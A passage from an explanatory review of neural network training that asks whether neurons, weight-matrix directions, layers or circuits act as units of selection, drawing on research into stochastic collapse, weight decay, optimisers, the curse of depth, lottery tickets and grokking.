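Losing the race also doesn't remove a neuron. Its weights stay near their starting values, where its small output does little good or harm, and only weight decay or noise shrinks them further. It loses because other neurons reached the same target first, not because it was faulty. Pinson offers the race as an explanation of "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can learn a task alone, but the theory doesn't cover networks with several hidden layers. In those networks, each neuron's inputs change as earlier layers learn, so its target would move from the start.

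### How noise can remove a useful neuron

Ordinary training estimates the gradient from small batches, and the resulting noise can eliminate neurons that the average gradient would keep. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from two conditions that gradient descent cannot undo. If a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, then its gradients are all zero and it never changes. If two neurons in a layer match in all of these parameters, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In either case, the network behaves like a smaller one from then on.

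Training is drawn into the trap because the noise on a neuron's weights shrinks as the weights do. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its average size stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves it at 0.75 of its original value, so over many steps it almost certainly approaches zero.

For a single parameter θ with a trap at zero, Chen and colleagues prove that zero attracts training if

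L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and repels it if the sum is negative. L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero, which is negative if zero is a peak. D measures the strength of the gradient noise and grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size, so D″(0) describes how fast the noise increases as θ moves away from zero. If that increase is fast enough, training can settle on a peak of the loss. For many parameters, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition.

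They also give a condition for one neuron with a single incoming and a single outgoing weight, trained on targets with random errors. The neuron collapses to zero when

σ′(0)·ηζ²/2 > |Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ²

Here σ′(0) is the slope of the activation function at zero, η is the learning rate and ζ is the standard deviation of the errors in the targets. The right side is the strength of the signal the neuron could learn. With a slope of 1, an input of 1, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, collapse requires ζ to be above about 4.5. If the target is only 0.01, a ζ of about 0.45 is enough. A neuron can therefore disappear even though keeping it would slightly lower the training loss.

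Chen and colleagues also trained two larger networks, the standard image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, because ReLU has extra symmetries that could create larger traps. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and grouped neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than 10%. Several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Batch size had no such simple effect, although in the theory the noise depends on batch size as directly as on learning rate.

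The number of independent neurons kept falling after training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, by about 10,000 steps. Longer training at the high learning rate left fewer independent neurons, and accuracy was higher when the rate was dropped later. Losing independent neurons therefore seems to help the finished network more than it hurts. But the removal of a component is poor evidence that it was faulty, since noise removes weak components whether they are right or wrong.

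Neurons that are near-copies of each other also complicate the neuron view. When two neurons have identical weights, removing one takes away half of their joint contribution, and gradient descent gives both the same updates. In a layer with such neurons, the cluster of near-copies is a better candidate for the unit that survives or fades than any neuron in it.

### Inactive neurons in language models

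In language models, neurons can also become inactive because engineers penalise activity. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the average absolute output of the hidden neurons, and trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1. In their gated feedforward layers, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, one of which first passes through a ReLU, so the neuron outputs zero whenever the ReLU does.

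Each feedforward layer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 hidden neurons. Without the activity penalty, an average of 911 were active per token. With the recommended penalty coefficient of 0.00002, the average fell below 30, while mean accuracy on seven reasoning tasks went from 46.4% to 46.2%. At five times that coefficient, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average, and performance had begun to decline.

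A neuron that is silent on most tokens isn't necessarily dead. If activity were spread evenly across neurons, an average of 30 active neurons per token would mean that each neuron fired on about one token in 190, and none would be dead. The same average could also come from a small group of neurons that fired often while the rest never fired. Activity was very uneven across tokens. In individual layers, the token that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times as many as the average token.

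Once a gated neuron is dead, the loss and the activity penalty both stop changing it. Weight decay still shrinks all its weights in proportion, but without a bias this doesn't change which inputs would open the gate, so only a change in earlier layers can revive the neuron. Cetin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that measures against dead neurons improve very sparse models, so at least some of these neurons could have been useful.

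### Whether a neuron has one job

If training strengthens or weakens whole neurons, it matters whether each neuron does only one job. A neuron with two unrelated jobs might do one well and the other badly, and shrinking its outgoing weights to reduce the errors from the second would also weaken the first.

For years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons commonly respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the natural unit of computation but not of human understanding, because so many neurons have mixed responses. The leading explanation for these responses was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate models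 that learn to re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Several findings from 2026 favour neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that language models' neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the older view. In the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

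Cammarata blames InceptionV1's design for much of the remaining confusion. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that kept the model's size and training data the same.

The figures for language models are more tentative. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two projects' percentages don't measure the same thing.

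In a more comparable recheck of GPT-2 XL itself, about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still mix concepts.

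*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, also concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, avoids part of the dispute by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. A neuron's outgoing weights are a fixed list of numbers, so it always adds the same list, scaled up or down and sometimes with the sign reversed. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on inputs that look unrelated, John the Ripper (a password-cracking program) and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

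A consistent output makes it easier to see how training would treat a neuron's errors, but it doesn't ensure that training removes them. Suppose the "John" neuron fires on 100 passages, and the name is right in 90 and wrong in 10. If each passage contributes equally to the gradient on the outgoing weights, training still strengthens the neuron's contribution, because it is right more often than wrong. To correct the errors, the incoming weights have to learn to exclude the 10 passages, or other neurons have to cancel the name there.

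A neuron can have a clear role without being necessary to the network. In Morcos and Barrett's deletion experiments, image-classifier neurons with an obvious role were no more important than the rest. Shone and Dunlap similarly report that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. For a fact stored this way, removing one neuron often has no distinct effect, so the neuron fails the removal test.

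## The view that layers and weight-matrix directions are the units

A neuron is a separate object because its activation function, such as ReLU, acts on its weighted sum alone, so blending two neurons changes what the network computes. In some places, though, a transformer multiplies two weight matrices with no activation function between them. An engineer could blend the numbers that pass between these matrices and undo the blending in the second matrix without changing what the network computes. A direction in the product of the two matrices is therefore a better candidate for the unit of selection than any one of those numbers. Whole layers are also candidates, because many of the later layers in large language models seem to do little.

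### Singular directions

The weights that connect a set of inputs to a set of outputs form a matrix, with one row per output and one column per input. Any matrix W can be split into a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input pattern, v, and produces one output pattern, u. Its strength, σ, is called a singular value and is never negative. The v's have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the u's. Here, a "direction" means one term of this sum, and the rank of a matrix is the number of directions with nonzero strength.

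Take the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7). If the two inputs are equal, it multiplies them by 1.2. If they are opposite, such as 1 and −1, it multiplies them by 0.2. These are its two singular values, and the matrix splits into

(0.6, 0.6; 0.6, 0.6) + (0.1, −0.1; −0.1, 0.1)

where a semicolon separates the rows. All four weights contain a share of both directions. Training could therefore remove the weaker direction completely and leave every weight at 0.6.

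### Weight decay on a product of two matrices

Suppose that W is the product of two trained matrices, W = ABᵀ, and that weight decay acts on both. The penalty then has a lower limit:

(λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights in A, and the σ's are the singular values of the product. Their sum is the nuclear norm. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. This is the matrix version of the inequality that makes weight decay a group lasso over ReLU neurons, but without a ReLU the groups are directions instead of neurons.

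Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that every local minimum of the loss with weight decay on A and B is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on W, among matrices of the rank that A and B allow. They also prove that under gradient flow the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially if the weights stay bounded. Weight decay therefore begins to act on directions in W long before training ends.

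They work out the result for a linear network with squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the network has enough hidden units, training lowers each singular value of the target by λ and removes any direction whose singular value is below λ. With the example matrix as the target and λ = 0.4, the singular values fall from 1.2 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0, and all four weights of the product end at 0.4. If W were a single trained matrix, the same decay would divide both singular values by 1.4, giving 0.857 and 0.143, and the rank would stay at two.

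Weight decay determines what happens to the direction but not to each hidden unit between A and B that carries it. Many ways of dividing the direction's contribution among those units have the same penalty, as with the two neurons that shared a contribution of 0.9.

In this simple setting, directions do well on the tests for a unit of selection. The final strength of each depends only on its strength in the target and on λ, and removing one from the trained product changes the error by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. But the direction that disappeared was part of the target, and losing it adds 0.02 to the loss. Weight decay removed it because it was weak, just as noise can remove a useful neuron.

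### Attention rank in language models

Attention heads contain two such products. A head scores the match between the tokens at positions i and j as

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

where the x's are the tokens' lists of numbers and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Only the product of the two affects the score. The value matrix, which extracts information from a token, and the output matrix, which adds it to the residual stream, also act only through their product.

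Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied the weight decay in the attention layers separately from the rest of the network. They measured the rank of the query-key and value-output matrix products as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their total. The rank of both products fell as weight decay rose, and the same happened in an image classifier.

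Performance changed only slightly as rank fell. It is usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. With feedforward decay at 0.25, test perplexity was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 with attention decay of 0.1, and 11.58 with 0.25. Of these three attention settings, 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity at all five feedforward settings. Raising attention decay from 0.1 to 0.25 therefore made language modelling worse, though some of the differences are close to the margin of error. Weight decay also changes more than rank, so the lost directions may not be the cause.

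Newer models seem to lose fewer directions at ordinary weight decay settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models and found that the common default of 0.1 left the attention products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-output product. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product held steady up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance.

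Higher decay also helped the models learn new tasks later. When Han and colleagues trained the OLMo-2 model for longer, raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased its validation loss from 2.609 to 2.706, but the model with higher decay did better after further training on reasoning tasks. They suggest that a lower query-key rank keeps a model from fitting noise. However, higher decay also reduced overfitting in general and made the models' internal representations easier to separate, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of rank.

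### How the optimiser changes the unit

Plain gradient descent moves a matrix in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the optimiser underlying AdamW, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, splits each matrix's update into singular directions and gives them all the same strength.

The difference is visible after one step of gradient descent. Suppose one matrix starts at zero, the target is the example matrix, and the loss is half the squared error. The table omits the learning rate.

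| Optimiser | First step | Strength for equal inputs | Strength for opposite inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.7, 0.5; 0.5, 0.7) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Adam | (1, 1; 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0; 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient, so it misses the weaker direction. This result depends on how the network codes its inputs and outputs. If it coded them as a sum and a difference, the target would be (1.2, 0; 0, 0.2), and Adam would give both directions a strength of 1. Gradient descent and Muon would treat the two directions as they did before.

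Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this dependence with pairs of small transformers that initially computed exactly the same function. Singh rotated every head's query and key matrices in one model of each pair without changing their product. Under gradient descent, the two models stayed matched except for rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and their query-key products differed by 56% by the end of training. Pairs trained with Muon diverged later, but no further than pairs that differed only by a tiny perturbation.

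Adam also spread its changes over more directions. By a measure of how many directions carry appreciable strength, the changes to the query-key products averaged 12.3 directions under gradient descent, 14.2 under a variant of Adam with one scale for all parameters, and 17.1 under Adam. Gradient descent from small weights strengthens a direction in proportion to its current size, so the gap between strong and weak directions widens. Adam weakens this effect because it rescales each parameter separately, which gives weak coordinates larger steps. Weight decay is unaffected by rotation, so AdamW combines a gradient step that works parameter by parameter with a decay that can act on whole directions.

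Muon's equal treatment of directions matters most for rare information. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon and Adam both learned almost perfectly about the people who appeared often, but Muon learned much better than Adam did about those who appeared rarely. They also prove that, in a simplified model, Muon learns rare and common facts at nearly the same rate. Whether Adam does too depends on whether different facts share coordinates.

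They also tried Muon on separate parts of a transformer trained on ordinary web text. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices gave 3.89, and using it only for the value, output and feedforward matrices gave 3.59. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the second group, which is thought to store facts.

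Muon usually leaves strength spread more evenly across directions in the finished weights as well. Wang and colleagues found this in their language models, and *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same for most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes. But keeping more directions doesn't always make a network better. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon did better than AdamW on a small language model that lost many directions under AdamW, but worse on a small image classifier that kept its directions under AdamW.

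Updating a weight matrix equally in every direction doesn't make its weights equally strong in every direction, either. *NuMuon* (2026) reports that the weights of Muon-trained language models are still concentrated in relatively few directions, enough to make the models easy to compress, although performance drops quickly under heavier compression. The weights probably become concentrated because steps in a consistently useful direction add up over training, while steps in directions that keep changing cancel out.

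The choice of optimiser also affects which layers can be removed. In *TAPIOCA* (2026), a pruning method could remove up to eight layers from small networks trained with Muon on noisy polynomial data. With Adam, the removable layers were mostly in the early and middle parts of the network, and with Muon they were in the middle and later parts.

### How much of their depth language models use

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B contributes, mostly on ten grade-school maths problems. The size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream drops sharply around the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers.

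To test this directly, the researchers ran each problem once normally and once with a single layer skipped, then measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed those outputs substantially. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but harmed next-token prediction just as much. When the researchers skipped late layers only on earlier tokens, the predictions for subsequent tokens hardly changed. Late layers therefore matter for the prediction at the current token, but other layers make little use of their outputs.

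Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The larger model appears to spread similar work over more layers. However, a good linear map shows only that the two layers hold similar information, which the models could have computed differently.

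*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defined effective depth as the point where layers stop mostly erasing what is in the residual stream and start mostly reinforcing it. On a test of everyday reasoning, the base models reached this point after 17 of 28 layers at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, 28 of 48 at 14 billion, and 44 of 64 at 32 billion. The ratio of effective depth to total layers was between 0.56 and 0.75 in 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, and 0.43 in the other. The ratio didn't rise for harder problems or for models trained to reason at length.

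These ratios depend heavily on the definition. Hu and colleagues also decoded the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final one, and looked for the point where the result began to resemble the model's actual prediction. This gave ratios of 0.75 to 0.97, apart from one outlier at 0.07, and the ratios rose slightly in larger models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable. The results are better evidence for a stable pattern across model sizes than for any particular count of wasted layers.

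In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in their number of layers. They then replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation, and counted the layer as having low effectiveness if the loss rose by no more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Low-effectiveness layers | Perplexity |
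|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

Of the 20 layers added between the smallest and largest models, only six count as effective. The exact counts are uncertain, because Muhtar and colleagues elsewhere give the 12-layer model an effectiveness score of 0.75, which would mean nine effective layers instead of 12. A layer with low effectiveness can still be useful, since the linear replacement keeps any linear computation the layer performed.

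### Why late layers change so little

The name for this pattern is the curse of depth, and the leading explanation concerns the size of the residual stream. In most current language models, each layer first normalises its input to a standard size, then adds its output to the stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(Norm(xₗ))

At the start of training, every layer's output therefore has about the same size, while the stream grows with each layer. Suppose that the embedding and each layer's output all have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The stream then has a variance of 4 when it reaches layer 4, so that layer's output, measured by standard deviation, is half as large as the stream. At layer 64 the output is only an eighth as large. Later layers are thus closer to the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged.

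Muhtar and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Sun and colleagues, which shows that very deep layers approach the identity function if the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. In Muhtar and colleagues' own models, the final variance rose with the number of layers, and layers in deeper models were closer to the identity.

Late layers could compensate by growing larger weights. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this, which suggests that less decay would improve the use of depth. Muhtar and colleagues found the opposite for moderate decay. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, raising the decay from zero to 0.1 lowered perplexity from 15.63 to 14.83 and raised the share of effective layers from 0.75 to 0.81. That gain is only one layer in 16, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary decay suppresses late layers. At a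 decay of 1.0 the share fell to 0.69 even though the variance was lower still, so low variance alone doesn't make layers effective.

### Selection against layers or a failure to train them

The skipping experiments suggest that training does not select against late layers, since removing one makes the network's current prediction worse. Selecting against a layer would mean that gradient steps weaken it because the network does better without it. A near-identity layer also still receives a gradient, unlike a dead neuron, so training can strengthen it whenever that would lower the loss.

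The alternative is that late layers could do more, but ordinary training never gets them to. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested this by starting with a shallow network and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers, four at a time, with training between insertions. The finished models had the same design as an ordinary 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters.

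On one reasoning task, the ordinary model's accuracy was close to its final value by layer 18, whereas the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. On maths word problems, the ordinary model scored 13.75% and the two kinds of grown model scored 16.07% and 18.59%. So late layers can contribute substantially in this design. New layers go into the middle, so the last layers are trained while the network is still shallow and has few spare layers, which may be why they remain important.

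The grown models had almost the same loss on held-out text as the ordinary one, at 1.96 and 1.97 compared with 1.96. A network that uses its late layers heavily therefore reaches about the same loss as one that doesn't. Gradient descent is then unlikely to move a network from one arrangement to the other, and the outcome depends on how training began. This fits a failure to train better than it fits selection, although the failure shows up in reasoning and not in the loss.

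Kapl and colleagues also tested a remedy for the growing variance that scales down each layer's normalised input according to its depth. It didn't improve the use of late layers. Models with the remedy reached their best performance at an earlier layer than ordinary models did, at both 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Growing variance may contribute to the curse of depth, but it can't fully explain it.

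Muhtar and colleagues' results are more favourable to the variance account. They tried several changes that make a network sparser, so that fewer of its parts interact at once. Sharing key and value matrices among attention heads halved the variance and raised the number of effective layers from 13 to 14 out of 16. Replacing each feedforward layer with a set of smaller networks, only a few of which process any given token, cut the variance to about a third and raised the share of effective layers from 0.81 to 0.94. This model had seven billion parameters in total, compared with one billion in the ordinary model, so its extra capacity could also have helped.

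They then doubled the depth from 16 to 32 layers while keeping the total at 1.2 billion parameters. The effective share fell from 0.75 to 0.53, and average accuracy on two reasoning tests dropped by half a point. Together, longer training texts, stronger weight decay and the two architectural changes brought the share back to 0.75 and raised accuracy to more than four points above the 16-layer model's. Both studies therefore show that a layer's importance depends on the training recipe as well as its position, which makes it hard to predict from the layer alone.

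The grown models also suggest that a single layer can be too small a unit. Kapl and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring groups of up to four middle layers did relatively little harm in these models. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers did much more harm, and did the most when the reversal crossed the boundary between two inserted groups. Within each group, the third layer used the outputs of almost all the layers before it. The group behaves more like a unit than its layers do, because each layer's contribution depends on its place in the group.

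## The view that circuits and subnetworks are the units

On the circuit view, training strengthens or weakens whole sets of connections that carry out a computation together, even when they aren't in neighbouring layers. Supporters disagree about where these sets come from. Some think a good subnetwork already exists among the random starting weights and training picks it out. Others think training builds several circuits for the same job, then strengthens the best one at the expense of the others.

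### Winning tickets

Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy. But if they give the small network that remains new random weights and train it again, it usually does worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the small network can do just as well if it gets its old starting weights back. Their procedure has four steps:

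1. Give a network random starting weights θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the smallest of the trained weights. The mask m records the result, with a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each that goes.
4. Return the surviving weights to their values in θ₀ and train this subnetwork alone.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated the cycle many times, deleting a fraction of the remaining weights each time. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network, and its test accuracy was higher. With only 3.6% of the weights, it did about as well as the full network. When they kept the connections of the 21% subnetwork but drew new random starting weights, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. So the starting weights mattered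 as well as the pattern of connections.

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random weights contains a subnetwork, which they call a winning ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in no more steps. The hypothesis is about whether this subnetwork exists, not whether gradient descent selects it. They also conjecture that gradient descent "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", which would make the subnetwork a unit of selection, but they describe this conjecture as untested.

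The experiment supports the hypothesis but provides little evidence for or against the conjecture. It trains the ticket after the rest of the network has been removed, so the same weights may have had a different function, and ended at different values, inside the full network. The mask also comes from a network that has finished training, so the experiment does not predict the winning ticket in advance. Pinson's account of a race between neurons is one attempt to explain what gives a ticket its advantage.

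### How much is there at the start

Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than other weights do. This is partly because the method keeps the weights that end up large, but it still rules out the simplest version of the conjecture, in which the ticket is already a trained circuit at the start, since its weights would then change little.

The starting weights also matter less in bigger networks. Frankle and Carbin could find winning tickets in two deeper image classifiers only by lowering the learning rate or raising it gradually at the start of training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) extended the method to much larger networks by resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training rather than from the start. The first part of training therefore helps to create the ticket in these networks.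 Resetting to the start probably fails because of noise from the random choice of batches. If researchers copy a network at the very start and train the copies on different batches, the copies can reach solutions separated by a region of high loss. Copies made a little later reach solutions connected by a straight line of low loss.

Some subnetworks perform well without training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reviews work on these "strong" lottery tickets. In one experiment, a large image classifier with random weights contained a subnetwork as accurate as a smaller, trained classifier. Theorists have also proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates a given target network.

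These results are weaker support for the conjecture than they sound, because deleting weights changes what the remaining neurons compute. Suppose an engineer replaces each weight and bias in the XOR network with a bundle of four parallel connections, with weights of 1, −1, 2 and −2. The weights in each bundle add up to zero, so every neuron outputs zero on every input. If the engineer then keeps only the connection with the right weight in each bundle, the result is the XOR network. Yet gradient descent could never find it, because the hidden neurons output zero and their outgoing weights cancel, which makes the gradient zero for every connection. The larger network contains an XOR circuit only in the sense that deleting the right connections would produce one.

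Sceptics also argue that there are too many possible functions for a random network to contain a neuron for each. With n on-off inputs there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions, which is 16 for two inputs and more than 10³⁰⁰ for ten. A random network may well contain a neuron that detects edges, but even a very large one is unlikely to contain a neuron that already responds to dogs. The number of subnetworks also grows exponentially with network size, which is why the proofs about strong tickets work. But if a subnetwork would recognise dogs only after everything around it was deleted, that ability does not lead gradient descent to strengthen it.

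A revised version of the conjecture replaces subnetworks with small changes to the weights. If training moves the weights only a little, the network's output is approximately

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∂f/∂θᵢ

where Δθᵢ is the change in parameter i. The starting weights fix the derivatives, so training can only choose how to mix them. Each possible mixture is a lottery ticket in this version, and training picks one that fits the data. The approximation generally improves as networks get wider. It works quite well even in the two-neuron example, where it gives 0.763 for a change in the output that is actually 0.8.

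These tickets are far more numerous than finished circuits, but they aren't subnetworks, because each one can involve every parameter. The approximation also omits part of ordinary training. Networks that follow it exactly tend to perform somewhat worse, and their neurons never learn to respond to new features. In Pinson's experiments, by contrast, neurons turned toward new directions before they grew.

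*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) directly examines what a ticket preserves. The networks had to detect whether at least one of several groups of four inputs was fully on. Most had only 16 or 32 hidden neurons, and the researchers could see which groups each neuron had learned to detect. In one representative run, the mask kept 25% of the hidden layer's weights.

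| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All weights, after training | 0.978 |
| Trained values, masked weights only | 0.725 |
| Starting values, masked weights only | 0.856 |
| Masked weights, retrained from their starting values | 0.963 |

The mask worked better on the starting weights than on the trained ones. Deleting weights from the untrained network produced many new detectors, which fits the view that choosing a mask is a kind of training. After retraining, the detector for a group was often on a different neuron than in the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of nearly formed detectors rather than a fixed set of neurons.

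Ordinary training of the full network rejected some promising detectors, most often on neurons that already served many other groups. Whether training kept a detector therefore depended on its neuron's other functions as well as on how close the detector was to completion. Bebchuk and Shavit don't claim that larger networks behave the same way.

### Grokking as competition

Grokking is better evidence that training can strengthen one subnetwork while weakening another. In grokking, a network first memorises the training examples, getting all of them right but doing little better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly generalises to the new ones too.

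Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied this jump in a task that extends XOR. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of three of them, but the network has to discover which three. The networks had 1,000 ReLU neurons and trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay.

Merrill and colleagues looked for the part of the network that controlled its answers by deleting the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and keeping the smallest set that left every prediction unchanged. At the jump, this set shrank by orders of magnitude. The final set had six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two.

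During training, these neurons had weight norms close to the average until shortly before the jump, when the norms began to grow rapidly. The norms of the neurons that had dominated while the network was memorising grew slightly and then fell toward zero. After the jump, the small group alone could reproduce the full network's answers.

Some of this pattern follows from the method. Merrill and colleagues picked the group by its large final weights, so those weights must have grown at some point. The timing is more informative. The weights grew together, just as the network began to generalise, and in this respect the group behaves like a unit. But its early weight norms didn't indicate that it would come to dominate, so the result doesn't show that an observer could predict a circuit's fate.

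The winning circuit wasn't the smallest possible one. Eight neurons can solve the task if each detects one combination of the three relevant inputs. Merrill and colleagues also give designs with six and four neurons, but none of their five runs ended with four.

### Why weight decay favours one circuit over another

A memorising circuit already gets every training example right, so it is not obvious why training would replace it. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that weight decay favours efficient circuits, which produce large logits (the scores a classifier computes for each possible answer) from a small weight norm. The loss keeps falling slightly as the correct answer's logit rises, but larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

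Suppose a generalising circuit requires a squared norm of 1 to give the correct answer a logit of 1, and a memorising circuit requires 4. On the training examples, only the total logit affects the loss. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, a circuit's logit is proportional to its squared norm. A total logit of 5 therefore requires a squared norm of 5 if it all comes from the generalising circuit and 20 if it all comes from the memorising one. Any mixture requires more than 5, so the network that produces this logit with the smallest squared norm has no memorising circuit.

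With a single layer, the squared norm grows with the square of the logit. To produce a logit of 5, the generalising circuit alone would need a squared norm of 25. If it produced 4 and the memorising circuit produced 1, the total would be only 16 + 4 = 20, so the less efficient memorising circuit shrinks but survives. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes are possible in a simplified model like this one.

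For the jump to come late, the generalising circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues got a delayed jump when the circuit met both conditions. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the network generalised from the start, and when the generalising circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

The account predicts that below some critical number of training examples, memorising needs smaller weights than generalising, because a memorising circuit needs larger weights for each example added and a generalising circuit does not. Varma and colleagues tested this with small transformers that learned addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained networks on the full dataset until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on a subset of the same examples. When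 the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other examples fell almost to zero. As they had predicted, the drop came at about the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay.

They also trained 200 networks from scratch on slightly more data than their estimate of the critical amount. At least six ended with middling accuracy on new examples, which suggests that both circuits survived.

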